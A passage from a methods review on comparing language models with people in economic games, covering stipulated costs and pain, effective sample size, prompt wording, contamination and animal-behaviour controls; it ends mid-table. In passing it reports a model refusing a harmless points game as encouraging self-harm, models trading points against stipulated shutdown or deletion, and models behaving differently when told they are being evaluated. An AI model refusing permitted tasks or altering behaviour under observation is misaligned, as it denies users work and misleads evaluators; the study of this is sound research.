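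In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) told five older models that completing a task would earn them $1,000. The models then reported more motivation and chose that task more often, but they didn't reliably do it better. They did worse when told that the task was futile or meaningless, so this kind of prompt could affect their performance. A dictator game records only a choice, so a model could respond sensibly to the amount of money even if the money had no value to it.

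### Points and scores

Points affect a model's choices mainly when the prompt makes them its goal. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told nine models to maximise points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. All nine chose 3 in all 50 runs. But telling a model to maximise its own points also tells it not to give them away.

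A score for answering questions might seem a better candidate, since developers train models to answer correctly. You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, tested this with seven open-weight models and 2,291 multiple-choice questions. The model could answer by itself or ask an expert, whose accuracy the prompt stated. A correct answer from either earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0, but asking cost points. The expected score from asking was therefore:

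**expert's accuracy − fixed fee − waiting cost**

If the expert is right 80% of the time, there is no fee and the waiting cost is 0.1 points, asking earns 0.7 points on average, so a model should ask only if its own chance of being right is below 70%. At the highest waiting cost, 1.5 points, asking always loses points, because even a correct expert answer scores −0.5 at best, while a wrong answer from the model scores 0. The models still asked in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials at that waiting cost.

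These models appear to fail the avoidance check, although they might have valued a correct answer more than the points. If so, they should have asked the expert for help much more often when the expert was more accurate. But when help was free, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% changed the rate of asking by between −4.3 and +5.6 percentage points. A model that maximised its score would have increased its rate by 42 to 72 percentage points.

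The models also did badly on the size check. In the main experiment, raising the waiting cost from 0 to 0.1 should have lowered the rate of asking by 10 to 16 percentage points, but the changes ranged from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 14.4. Six of the seven models also asked more often at the highest waiting cost than at zero. In a variant where the prompt also gave the expected score from asking, the first waiting cost increased asking in all seven models, by 0.7 to 12.0 points.

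The models also did not trade points for accuracy at a stable rate. Raising the expert's accuracy and the cost of asking by the same amount leaves the expected score from asking unchanged, but in one test it made Qwen3-4B ask the expert 7.6 percentage points more often.

The models identified the stated cost correctly at least 97% of the time, but were much worse at combining it with the accuracies. In a purely numerical task, they picked the higher-scoring action in only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. When given both expected scores, they did so in 83.4% to 99.7%. Weak arithmetic therefore explains some of the mistakes, but probably not the increase in asking when the prompt already gave the expected score. The wording may have acted as a cue, since five models asked more often when told that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points deducted.

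The seven models were fairly small, and You and colleagues had switched off their reasoning. In a wider test of 46 models, including GPT-6 Sol, 28 clearly asked more than 5% of the time at the highest cost, and 16 clearly asked more than half the time. This failure is common but not universal, and training can reduce it. Fine-tuning three models on the scoring rules cut the points they lost through bad choices by 59% to 87% on new questions, although their choices became less consistent between conditions with equal expected scores.

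A helping experiment that took points from one of the untrained models for helping would be poor evidence of sacrifice. If mentioning the loss of points made the model choose the helpful option more often, the model would even look more generous as the loss grew.

### Turns, computing power and the job itself

Limited turns are a better candidate for a cost than imaginary money, because the software stops the agent when they run out. The owners in Choudhury and colleagues' study stopped helping when turns became scarce. But a turn is valuable only while the agent still has work to do, so the experimenter has to make sure that helping uses up turns the agent needs.

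A loss of computing power that exists only in the prompt is a weaker candidate for a cost. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) adapted Keeling and colleagues' game so that choosing 3 also brought a loss, such as reduced computing power, restrictions, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth version, choosing 2 brought free time. They varied the intensity of the loss or free time from 0 (none) to 10 and tested eight models.

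Only five of the 48 combinations of model and consequence showed a clear, orderly response to intensity, and 26 showed no trade-off. When the consequence was reduced computing capacity, GPT-4o switched away from the highest-scoring option at an intensity of about 2, while Claude Opus 4.1 chose that option at every intensity. When the consequence was deletion, Opus 4.1 gave up the extra point at any intensity above 0, so its choices did not distinguish between a small loss and a large one.

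Doing worse at an assigned job is probably the best candidate for a cost, since developers train agents to finish their work and agents pursue it without any promise of a reward. To check this, an experimenter could first offer the agent a chance to abandon part of its job for no benefit to anyone. If doing worse is a cost, the agent should decline. The experimenter would then vary how much of the job the agent must sacrifice to help and how much the recipient would gain. The agent should help less often as the sacrifice grows and more often as the benefit grows. But agents usually work for someone else, so a failed job may hurt the user more than the agent.

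### States described as painful

In their main experiment, Keeling and colleagues told each model that choosing option 3, which scored highest, would bring "a momentary feeling of pain". The prompt rated the pain from 1 to 10 or described it with words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Another version attached pleasure to option 2. Four of the nine models showed at least one trade-off, in which most of their answers switched away from 3 once the pain or pleasure became intense enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every intensity. Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused to play on the grounds that the game encouraged self-harm, which suggests that safety training affected the results.

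The switches are some evidence that those models responded to the size of the loss. The experiment did not directly test avoidance, because the painful option always earned an extra point. It also only partly tested exchange, because the researchers varied the intensity of the pain but never the number of points. A model could have switched because it had a rule against pain above a certain level. If the painful option earned 30 points instead of 3, a model that weighed pain against points should tolerate more pain.

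Even a model that passed all three checks might only be using information about how pain motivates people. Keeling and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest looking for evidence inside the models.

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, examined the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, which nearly always avoided the painful option, however intense the pain. They could tell from this activity whether a prompt mentioned pain or pleasure, and how intense the prompt said it was, although intensity made almost no difference to the model's choices about pain. They could also change the model's preference between options 2 and 3 by altering the activity. These results fit Keeling and colleagues' suggestion that a model following a general rule against pain might still represent pain in finer detail. But the words in the prompts also differed, and a simple word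 count recovered much of the same information.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, tried to produce a pain-like state in a language model instead of describing one. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes text about pain from other text, including text about fear and sadness. They then added this pattern to Qwen 2.5 32B while it chose between a button that "relieves your pain" and one that did nothing.

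| What the researchers added | How often the model pressed the relief button |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% |
| A random pattern of the same strength | 81% |
| The pain pattern | 56% |

The model should have pressed the relief button more often if the added state were a cost to it, especially as relief was free. But the pain pattern also disrupted its choices in general. For example, the model chose to delete its own weights rather than turn on a lamp 88% of the time, compared with 1% without the pattern. A model in this condition might fail to seek relief even from a state it would otherwise avoid.

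The first row raises a more serious problem for experiments with stipulated pain. The model pressed the relief button 86% of the time even when there was no added pain to relieve. The researchers had first trained it not to deny having feelings, which may have raised the figure. Still, the result suggests that the word "pain" alone can produce apparent pain avoidance.

### Paid people and unpaid models

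In many experiments, the people were paid and the models were not, so payment could explain part of the difference between them. Several studies of the dictator game found that people gave less when the money was real, while others found no difference.

*Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2025) found that the effect of real payment depended on the sum. When 1,195 people in the UK were asked to divide £1, they gave about 42% on average whether the researchers paid everyone, one person in ten, or nobody. In a second experiment, with 308 people and £5, the average was 31.4% when the instructions promised real payment, 42.4% when one person in ten was paid, and 41.1% when the instructions called the payments hypothetical.

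In both experiments, hypothetical gifts clustered more tightly around an even split than real ones. *Imagine being a nice guy* reports that small real payments made equal divisions less common and both spiteful and generous choices more common. Payment can therefore change the spread of gifts even when it does not change the average.

People also misunderstand instructions about hypothetical money. Brañas-Garza and colleagues gave each of another 299 people one of three wordings of such instructions and asked how likely it was that someone would receive real money.

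| Wording | Average estimated chance of real money | People who expected none |
|---|---|---|
| Participants imagine the decision | 40% | 10% |
| Payments are "hypothetical" | 30% | Under 30% |
| "Unfortunately, the money you earn is not real" | 10% | 70% |

The choice of human comparison group can change the conclusion about a model. In the £5 experiment, a model that always gave half would give about 19 percentage points more than paid people, but only 9 points more than unpaid people. The unpaid group is the fairer comparison for studying what people and models say they would give, or what they think is reasonable. In that case, both the people and the models should be told that the money is not real.

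A hypothetical comparison can't show which group is more willing to make a sacrifice, because neither group makes one. Participants in FeldmanHall and colleagues' study kept far more money when the choice between money and another person's pain seemed real. To compare sacrifices, researchers would need to pay the people and give the model a loss that had passed the three checks.

### Spending someone else's money

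An agent that shops or negotiates for a user usually spends the user's money. If it gives some away without permission, the user bears the cost, and the gift may be a breach of duty, as it would be if a cashier gave away money from the till. An agent that refuses to give may therefore be acting out of loyalty to its user rather than selfishness.

The same problem arises when an agent gives up a user's time or comfort. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) examines how much money language models require before accepting an inconvenience on their user's behalf. Small changes to the prompt altered the decisions substantially, and changing its language had the largest effect. An agent could therefore give up its user's comfort for less money than the user would accept.

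Observers don't seem to think a model should keep as much as possible for the person it represents. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, published in January 2026, 1,153 people in the UK rated how appropriate 11 ways of dividing £10 were. Some read that a person chose the division, and others that the person had delegated the choice to a language model. Both groups rated an even split highest, but eight of the 11 divisions got lower ratings when the model made them. The difference was larger for divisions that favoured the model's user than for those that favoured the recipient.

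The rating for an even split also fell, by about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, so people may have objected partly to the delegation itself. In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States had no clear objection to a model rejecting an ultimatum offer on someone's behalf, although a rejection costs that person money.

These ratings measure what other people find appropriate, but the owner of the money may want something different. An experimenter should therefore tell the model whose money it is dividing and whether the owner allows gifts. If a model gives money away only with permission, its refusals without permission are not evidence of selfishness. Its permitted gifts still cost the owner, not the model, so people in the matching task should divide a third person's money under the same permission.

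## Sampling, wording and prior exposure

A researcher who runs one language model 1,000 times gets 1,000 answers from a single system, and those answers usually resemble one another far more than the answers of 1,000 people do. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology, analysing them as 1,000 participants leaves the average unchanged but makes its confidence interval much too narrow.

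### How many subjects a model provides

Statisticians face the same problem in schools and hospitals, where people in one class or on one ward tend to resemble each other. They calculate an effective sample size, which is the number of fully independent answers that would give the same precision:

**Effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

N is the total number of answers and m is the number from each group. The correlation ρ (rho) is the share of the total variation that lies between groups. Every answer counts in full if ρ is 0, but each group counts only once if ρ is 1, because everyone in it answers identically. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives an example with 20 students in each group and a ρ of 0.05. The divisor is 1.95, so the researcher needs almost twice as many students as if ρ were 0.

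Groups of model runs are much larger, so even a small ρ matters. In their punishment game, Liu and colleagues ran four models 1,017 times each, so N is 4,068 and m is 1,017. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 1,016 × 0.5 = 509, and the 4,068 runs are equivalent to about 8 independent observations.

| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,068 |
| 0.01 | 365 |
| 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 |
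| 1 | 4 |

The true value of ρ for this experiment is unknown. For comparison, Bin Tareaf's results for 12 models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma imply a ρ of about 0.9. Cooperation ranged from 0% to 100% across models, while runs of the same model mostly differed by a few points. Liu and colleagues gave each run a different persona, which probably lowers ρ.

Running each model more times barely increases the effective sample size. With a ρ of 0.5, running the four models 10,000 times each would still give an effective sample size of 8, whereas running 40 models 100 times each would give 79. Even these figures assume that the models are independent of each other, and *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that they are not. Two of Liu and colleagues' four models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, share a base model.

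The figure of 8 applies to claims about language models in general. For a claim about one of the four models, its 1,017 runs are enough to estimate how often it punishes under that prompt to within a few percentage points. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) also matches the unit of analysis to the claim. The unit is the model when a study compares models, the prompt when it compares prompts, and the session when it tests whether one model's answers are repeatable. Lin advises treating results from fewer than about five models as a description of those models only.

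Prompts need the same care. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. For one measurement, counting each answer separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

### Personas and the spread of answers

Personas make a model's answers more varied, but those answers are not equivalent to a sample of different people, because the same model simulates how every persona would behave.

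Liu and colleagues found that runs with personas resembled people more closely than runs without them. Part of this resemblance may arise because each persona included a participant's result on a questionnaire about dividing resources between oneself and someone else, which classed people as prosocial or self-regarding. That result gives the model a strong hint about how its character should treat others.

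A persona can also completely change how a model plays a game. Two of the models Bin Tareaf tested always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma until he gave them a self-interested persona, and then they never cooperated.

Without personas, most models' answers vary much less than people's. Wu and colleagues measured this on CogGym, their platform for running the same experiment on people and models. The spread of repeated answers was 72% of the human spread for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus.

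A narrow spread can make trivial effects look large, because researchers often report effects in standard deviations. Suppose a change in the prompt raises the average gift by 3 points. If gifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, as they might in people, the effect is 0.15 standard deviations, which is small. If a model's gifts have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same 3-point increase is 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large. Researchers should report effects in dollars or percentage points as well.

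When Wu and colleagues instead asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict how a group of people would answer, the median mismatch with the human distribution in text experiments fell from 0.29 to 0.11, where 0 is a perfect match. But this measures how well the model predicts people, not how the model itself behaves.

### Which people to compare with

The human samples vary just as much. Liu and colleagues tested native Chinese speakers with an average age of 24, Ou and colleagues used data from 82 women, and Cheung and colleagues began with a representative American sample. Bin Tareaf notes that the published averages he used as benchmarks come overwhelmingly from Western university students.

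The best-known evidence that this matters comes from Joseph Henrich and colleagues, who ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and subsistence farmers. In their 2001 report, average offers ranged from 26% of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% in the Indonesian whaling village of Lamalera. Two of the models in Araujo and Uhlig's study averaged offers of 62% and 68%, which would be very unusual among students but only somewhat high in Lamalera. Researchers who report that a model is or isn't "human-like" should therefore say which people they mean.

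Some tests have an answer key but no human sample. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave questions from nine such tests to 117 people. People agreed with the key 70% of the time on average, and 72% in a test of moral permissibility. A model with full marks on that test would disagree with more than a quarter of people's answers.

### Why "no significant difference" is not likeness

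A small or noisy study can miss a large difference between a model and people, so the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that they behave alike. Researchers sometimes draw that conclusion anyway, and the worse the study, the more likely it is to produce the non-significant result they base it on.

An equivalence test requires evidence that two groups are similar. The researcher decides in advance how large a difference counts as negligible, then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. In a hypothetical example, people offer 40% in the ultimatum game and the margin is 5 percentage points either way.

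| Model's offer minus people's | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 points, few runs | −4 to +10 | No significant difference | Likeness not shown |
| +3 points, many runs | +2 to +4 | Significant difference | Equivalent |
| +8 points, many runs | +6 to +10 | Significant difference | Likeness not shown |

The second study is much better evidence of likeness than the first, because it shows that the gap is real but small. The first study's data are compatible with a gap of 10 points, even though it does better on the ordinary test.

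Bin Tareaf used equivalence tests in SILICA, his audit of 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). He set the margins before the first run, at 5 percentage points for ultimatum offers and dictator gifts, and 10 for public goods contributions.

| Behaviour | Human benchmark | Models equivalent to it |
|---|---|---|
| First-round contribution to the public good | 50% | 8 of 11 |
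| Last-round contribution | 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum offer | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator gift | 28% | 0 of 12 |

The models therefore often contributed at the human level in the first round of a public goods game, but never in the last round. Seven of the 11 contributed more in the last round than in the first.

Even the eight matches are only between averages. Qwen3-14B passed by contributing almost exactly half in every run, whereas people's contributions vary widely. The test also treated the human benchmark as exact, although it is an estimate.

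### When the wording decides the answer

A large sample does not help if the answers depend on something other than the moral choice. Takemoto used tens of thousands of scenarios to estimate whether models prefer to spare the young, the fit, the many and so on. In each scenario, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the model must choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2", in which different people or pets die. Oh and Demberg (2025) reran this study in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* and found an extreme example of the problem.

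Oh and Demberg first got almost the same results from Llama 2 7B. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of the model's apparent preferences reversed, and it almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer.

The original scenarios were unbalanced, so a model that chose only by label appeared to have moral preferences. In about three quarters of the scenarios that varied the number of victims, choosing Case 1 spared the larger group. A model that tended to answer "Case 1" therefore appeared to favour saving more lives, and for the same reason it appeared to favour old people over young ones.

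Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and tested four models with 16 versions of the prompt. They swapped the labels and the scenarios, changed the punctuation, and made other small changes to the instructions.

| Model | Answers that changed, "Case" labels | Answers that changed, letter labels | Scenarios with the same answer in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 58% | 0% |
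| Mistral 7B | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 25% | 12.6% |

Chance could account for much of the poor results in the last column, because the models chose their words partly at random. Suppose a model picks one of two options 70% of the time, however the researcher words the question. Two of its answers will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and 16 answers will all agree only about 0.3% of the time. To separate the effect of wording from chance, a study needs to measure how often the answer changes when the same prompt is repeated.

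However, chance alone cannot raise the rate of change above 50%. Mistral changed 78% of its answers when the two scenarios swapped places under the "Case" labels, so it was mostly choosing by label.

As a control, Oh and Demberg also offered an easy choice between killing people and sparing them. Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare them 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% with letters, so it could follow the instructions. Oh and Demberg conclude that such models are incapable of complex moral reasoning. The results better support the weaker conclusion that this model had slight preferences in most dilemmas and that trivial features of the prompt could outweigh them. It was more consistent about sparing people over pets and saving more lives, where most people also have clear preferences.

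These models are now old, but newer ones still respond to wording, as Huang found with the lean towards "no". Missing answers are also a problem. Oh and Demberg left out Llama 2 13B because it nearly always replied that it could not choose, which they considered a good response. Studies that drop such replies describe only the models that made the required choice, and only the occasions when they did.

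### Changes of form and changes of content

Bin Tareaf separated changes of wording that only present the same information differently, such as listing two actions in the opposite order, from those that alter what the model is told or how it works, such as a moralised description of the game. Behaviour changed significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons of the first kind and 56 of 111 of the second, so most of the instability was a reasonable response to content. But each altered version of the repeated games had only about ten runs per model, so the other 63 changes of the first kind may have had effects too small to detect.

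Some of the eight were very large. Swapping the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. Presenting the persona as a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen2.5-7B's public goods contributions by 21 points. Among the other changes, asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step, which many researchers would consider a neutral instruction, reduced its cooperation by 99 points.

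The usual remedy in human experiments also works here. Half of the runs should list the actions in each order, and the researcher should write several neutral versions of the prompt in advance, as Einwiller and colleagues did with ten versions of the dictator game. The researcher should report the result for each version as well as the average. If a model cooperates 85% of the time in one order and 27% in the other, the average of 56% doesn't describe its behaviour in either order.

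A deliberate change can also convey more information than the researcher intended. In Lin's example, a model told that a product costs 8 dollars instead of 5 may infer that competitors' prices have risen too, so its answer reflects more than the price of one product. Similarly, a dictator game with 10,000 dollars may suggest a legal dispute or an inheritance, whereas one with 10 dollars suggests a classroom exercise. The prompt should state what stays the same when the sum changes.

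### Practice, attention checks and suspicion

People in these experiments usually get instructions, practice rounds and a quiz, and researchers often exclude anyone who fails an attention check. Models often get one prompt and no practice, which can make the comparison unfair. For example, earlier research had found that people handled sentences with deeply nested clauses better than language models did, but only the people had received training. In a 2024 study, the psychologist Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, and large models then outperformed the people.

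Excluding participants can also make the comparison unfair. If a researcher removes inattentive people but keeps every answer from a model that misread the rules, the human average describes only careful participants. Both groups should take the same quiz, get the same corrections and face the same exclusion rule. The researcher should also report the results without exclusions, since people who fail a check may differ morally as well as in attention.

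An example in a practice round can suggest an answer as well as teach the rules, for instance by showing a dictator giving half. A practice round should use several different divisions, or a game with no moral content.

Suspicion of being tested is harder to equalise. People in a laboratory know they are in an experiment, but they may doubt what they are told about it, as students in the five-mice experiment did. Someone who thinks the other player doesn't exist has no reason to be generous to them, and someone who thinks the experimenter is watching may be generous just to look good.

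A model may have both kinds of doubt, usually with good reason, because the other player is often just a line of text. Suspicion can mask the behaviour a researcher wants to measure, as it did in the *Value Leakage* experiments when models read a note announcing an evaluation.

CogGym's prompts avoid the guessing by telling every model, "You are a participant in a cognitive science experiment." This gives models the same basic knowledge as people in a laboratory. But it may lead a model to imitate a typical participant, and the result may not predict what the model does in ordinary use. The better human comparison for ordinary use is a field experiment, in which people make a real choice without knowing that anyone is studying them.

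The researcher could run the task with and without the announcement and see whether the model's choices change. After the last choice, the researcher should ask both people and models how likely they thought it was that the other player was real, and what they thought the study was about. A model's answer is weaker evidence than a person's because the question may create the suspicion that the model reports, so the effect of the announcement on the model's choices is the better measure.

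### Games the models have read about

A model may recognise the game even if it doesn't identify the situation as a test. Researchers have described the ultimatum game in thousands of papers, so a model that rejects a low offer may be reproducing a published result. AI benchmark researchers call this contamination. The model could also reject the offer after weighing the payoffs, and in the standard game the two explanations usually predict the same behaviour.

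SILICA separates them by changing the payoffs so that the published result is no longer advantageous. Bin Tareaf ran four versions of each game. The first was standard, the second had a new cover story, and the third also had different numbers. In the fourth version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was the best choice in every round. In the fourth version of the ultimatum game, a responder who rejected an offer received 40 of the 100 points instead of nothing.

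A responder who wants points should now reject offers below 40 and accept offers above 40. One who imitates typical human behaviour should reject offers below about a third of the total. Their choices differ only for offers between roughly 30 and 40, and most models never faced such an offer because each model responded to its own offers. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every responder a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points, including 33 and 37.

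| What happened to the acceptance threshold when rejection paid 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| It was where the incentive required | 1 |
| It moved part of the way | 2 |
| It moved the wrong way | 2 |
| It did not move | 3 |
| It appeared for the first time, at the usual human level | 1 |
| The model never had a clear threshold | 3 |

R1-Distill, in the first row, was the only model trained in reasoning. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. Qwen3-32B, in the fifth row, shows the clearest sign of prior exposure. It rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although rejecting them would have earned more points. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when it could have had 40, which suggests that it did not respond to the payoffs at all.

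An overall rejection rate would hide these differences. Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 rejected nearly every offer when rejection paid 40, which looks sensible because most offers were lower than that. But they also rejected nearly every offer in the standard version, where any offer was worth more than rejection.

Bin Tareaf's standard may be too strict, however, because it assumes that the responder cares only about points. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder also dislikes having less than the proposer (α) and having more (β). If both weights are 0.6 and the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, this responder should reject offers below about 27 in the standard version and below about 35 in the altered one. That fits Qwen3-14B, which rejected offers up to 25 and 33 respectively. Suitable weights would also fit the other model in the second row. Two thresholds are too few to show that either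 model dislikes inequality, but moving only "part of the way" need not be a mistake. On this reading, three of the 12 models, rather than one, responded sensibly to the new payoffs.

The altered prisoner's dilemma gave another sign that the model was repeating a learned pattern. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds, although defecting no longer had any advantage. People often defect in the last round of the standard game, when the other player can't retaliate. The model may have learned to do this from published experiments or from general advice about the ends of games.

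### What a memory test can miss

A simpler check is to ask a model whether it recognises the experiment. Bin Tareaf did this in separate sessions, and recognition did not predict any of the behaviour he measured. Wu and colleagues asked models to name the paper an experiment came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title in 29 of 175 cases (17%), and Claude Opus 4.7 in 3%. Models fitted the human results slightly better when their answers were closer to the correct title, but the correlations were about 0.1 and not statistically significant.

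That is weak evidence that prior exposure is harmless. With samples of this size, a correlation of 0.1 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a modest one of about 0.25. Naming a title is also a poor measure of exposure, because a model may have learned that people usually offer 40% without learning which papers reported it. Changing the payoffs is a better test because it measures the behaviour directly.

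Changing the payoffs can also mislead if some other cue produces the familiar answer. In SILICA's naming game, 24 copies of a model had to agree on one of ten names. In five models, all of the first 20 pairs agreed immediately, always on the first name in the list. When Bin Tareaf gave each copy its own random order of the names, the models still settled on the same name, but took 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. Part of the instant agreement, which had looked like memory of a published experiment, therefore came from the shared order of the list.

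SILICA's 9,115 runs cover 12 models in detail, but all are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results don't show how the largest current models behave. The promising result for reasoning comes from one model that completed only part of the programme. Each model played the altered bargaining games in only two runs of 50 games. Bin Tareaf grades almost every finding as exploratory. The method is more useful than the scores because anyone can apply the same altered games to newer models.

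### Fresh data from people and models

CogGym generates the human task and the model's prompt from the same document, so a researcher can change a story or a payoff once and collect new answers from people and models. This helps address prior exposure, because a model whose training ended before the new experiment was run cannot have read its results.

The platform also provides a realistic standard for how closely a model should match people. Wu and colleagues repeatedly split the human participants into two random halves and measured how well one half's average answers fitted the other's. After correcting for the smaller groups, they found a fit of 0.93 for text experiments, where 1 is perfect. The best of 50 models reached only 0.59.

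Wu and colleagues checked each converted experiment against the original on ten points, including instructions, order, response scales and practice, and asked the original researchers to review the result. These checks make it less likely that a difference between people and models comes from a faulty conversion. Fit varied widely even between experiments from the same paper, so a model's overall score on moral judgement is a poor guide to its fit on any one paradigm. CogGym cannot yet run repeated games, while SILICA includes them but relies on published human averages. A study of repeated moral choices would need SILICA's altered payoffs and new human participants to play the same altered games as the models.

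### A checklist of controls

Before collecting data:

- Decide whether the claim is about one model, several named models or models in general, and choose the unit to fit.
- Name the human population, and recruit new participants if the published sample doesn't match it.
- Set the main comparison, the equivalence margin and the rules for exclusion in advance.
- Write several neutral versions of the prompt, and balance the order and labels of the options.
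- Check that the payoff is a cost or benefit to both kinds of subject.
- Include an altered version in which the published answer is no longer the best one, and give it to people as well.

While running the experiment:

- Give people and models the same instructions, practice, quiz and corrections.
- Tell both the same thing about being in an experiment, and vary that statement for some of the runs.
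- Use a fixed series of offers or messages, so that every subject faces the same choices.
- Include an easy version with an obvious answer, to check that subjects understand the format.
- Repeat identical prompts, to measure how much answers vary by chance.
- Record the exact model version, date, settings and full replies, because developers can change a model without changing its name.

When analysing the results:

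- Report the number of models, prompts and sessions separately from the number of answers.
- Compare the spread of answers and the response curves as well as the averages.
- Report refusals and unreadable answers, and show how the result changes if they count.
- Give the results for each wording and each model before combining them.

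## Inferring a capacity from behaviour

Even a well-controlled experiment records only what a subject did, and different capacities can produce the same choice. Researchers who study animals have faced this problem for more than a century. They cannot ask a rat why it opened a door, so they vary the experiment until the possible explanations predict different behaviour. Three of their disputes concern behaviour that researchers now also test in language models.

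### Rats that free a trapped cagemate

In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011), Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason housed rats in pairs for two weeks. They then shut one rat from each pair in a narrow tube in the middle of an arena and let the other move freely around it. The tube's door opened only from the outside, and nobody trained the free rat to open it. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 free rats learned to open the door. In control conditions, such as an empty tube or one holding a toy rat, only 5 of 40 did.

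The controls show that the rats were not opening the door for its own sake, but they may have wanted company. The researchers then changed the set-up so that the tube opened into a separate compartment, and the free rats kept opening it. But the rats had already learned that opening the door brought a companion, so they may have continued out of habit. Alan Silberberg and colleagues tested this possibility in *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain "rescue" behavior in rats* (2014). In their experiment, the door released the cagemate into a separate compartment from the start, and the free rats showed little sign of learning to open it. They did learn once the two could meet.

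In *Rats demonstrate helping behavior toward a soaked conspecific* (2015), Nobuya Sato and colleagues tested more directly whether rats respond to another rat's need or just want its company. One rat was in a pool, and the other could open a door to let it out. Free rats learned to open the door when the pool held water but rarely opened it when the pool was dry, although they could have had company either way. This is decent evidence that the other rat's distress made a difference. The free rat may still have wanted only to end something it found unpleasant, and the experiment doesn't settle whether that could count as a moral reason.

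### Chimpanzees with free food to give

In *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members* (2005), Joan Silk and colleagues let chimpanzees choose between an option that fed only the chooser and one that also delivered food to the next enclosure. The chooser got the same food either way. The chimpanzees chose the second option no more often when a partner was in the next enclosure than when it was empty. Without that comparison, a chimpanzee that simply preferred the option with more food would have looked generous.

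In *Spontaneous prosocial choice by chimpanzees* (2011), Victoria Horner and colleagues got the opposite result. They suspected that the earlier equipment had been too complicated and the visible food distracting, so they had seven chimpanzees pick one of two coloured tokens and hand it to the experimenter. One colour earned food for both the chooser and its partner, and the other only for the chooser. The experimenters wrapped the food in paper, so the chooser could hear its partner unwrapping a share. All seven preferred the token that fed both, but they chose it less often when the partner begged or put pressure on them.

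If a chimpanzee doesn't understand that the second portion goes to its partner, its choices aren't evidence of whether it is generous. Some versions of the task therefore include a comprehension test, in which the experimenter opens the door between the enclosures so that the chooser can collect both portions itself. A chimpanzee that understands the equipment should then choose the option with two portions.

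Even chimpanzees that understand a task may help a partner by accident. In *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* (2016), Claudio Tennie, Keith Jensen and Josep Call gave two groups the same action to perform. The action released food to a partner in one group and stopped the partner from getting food in the other. The chimpanzees performed it regardless of its effect. An experimenter testing only the first group might have concluded that they were helpful.

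### Chimpanzees in the ultimatum game

Jensen, Call and Tomasello ran a simplified ultimatum game in *Chimpanzees are rational maximizers in an ultimatum game* (2007). One chimpanzee, the proposer, chose between two trays that each divided ten raisins, such as eight for itself and two for the responder, or five each. The proposer pulled the chosen tray halfway, and if the responder didn't pull it the rest of the way, neither got anything. Proposers usually chose the tray that gave them eight, and responders accepted nearly every offer above zero. In an earlier experiment with the same divisions, about 44% of human responders rejected two out of ten when the proposer could have offered five.

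In *Chimpanzees play the ultimatum game* (2013), Darby Proctor and colleagues had one chimpanzee, the proposer, choose between two tokens that each stood for a way to divide six banana slices with a partner. One token gave them three slices each, and the other gave the proposer five and the partner one. Proposers preferred the selfish token when the partner had no say, but shifted towards the equal one when the partner had to hand the token back before either could eat. Proctor and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees, like people, make fairer offers when they need the other's agreement.

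Jensen and his co-authors replied that responders in the new experiment still accepted every token they were offered. Proposers had therefore never seen an unfair offer fail, and it is unclear whether the responders knew that they could refuse. The 2007 experiment has better evidence that responders knew this, because they often left the tray alone when it held nothing for them. But the responders' behaviour doesn't explain why the proposers' choices changed.

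### The same controls for a language model

Most of the controls from these disputes have a fairly direct counterpart in experiments on language models.

| Control in the animal experiment | Explanation it tests | Counterpart for a language model |
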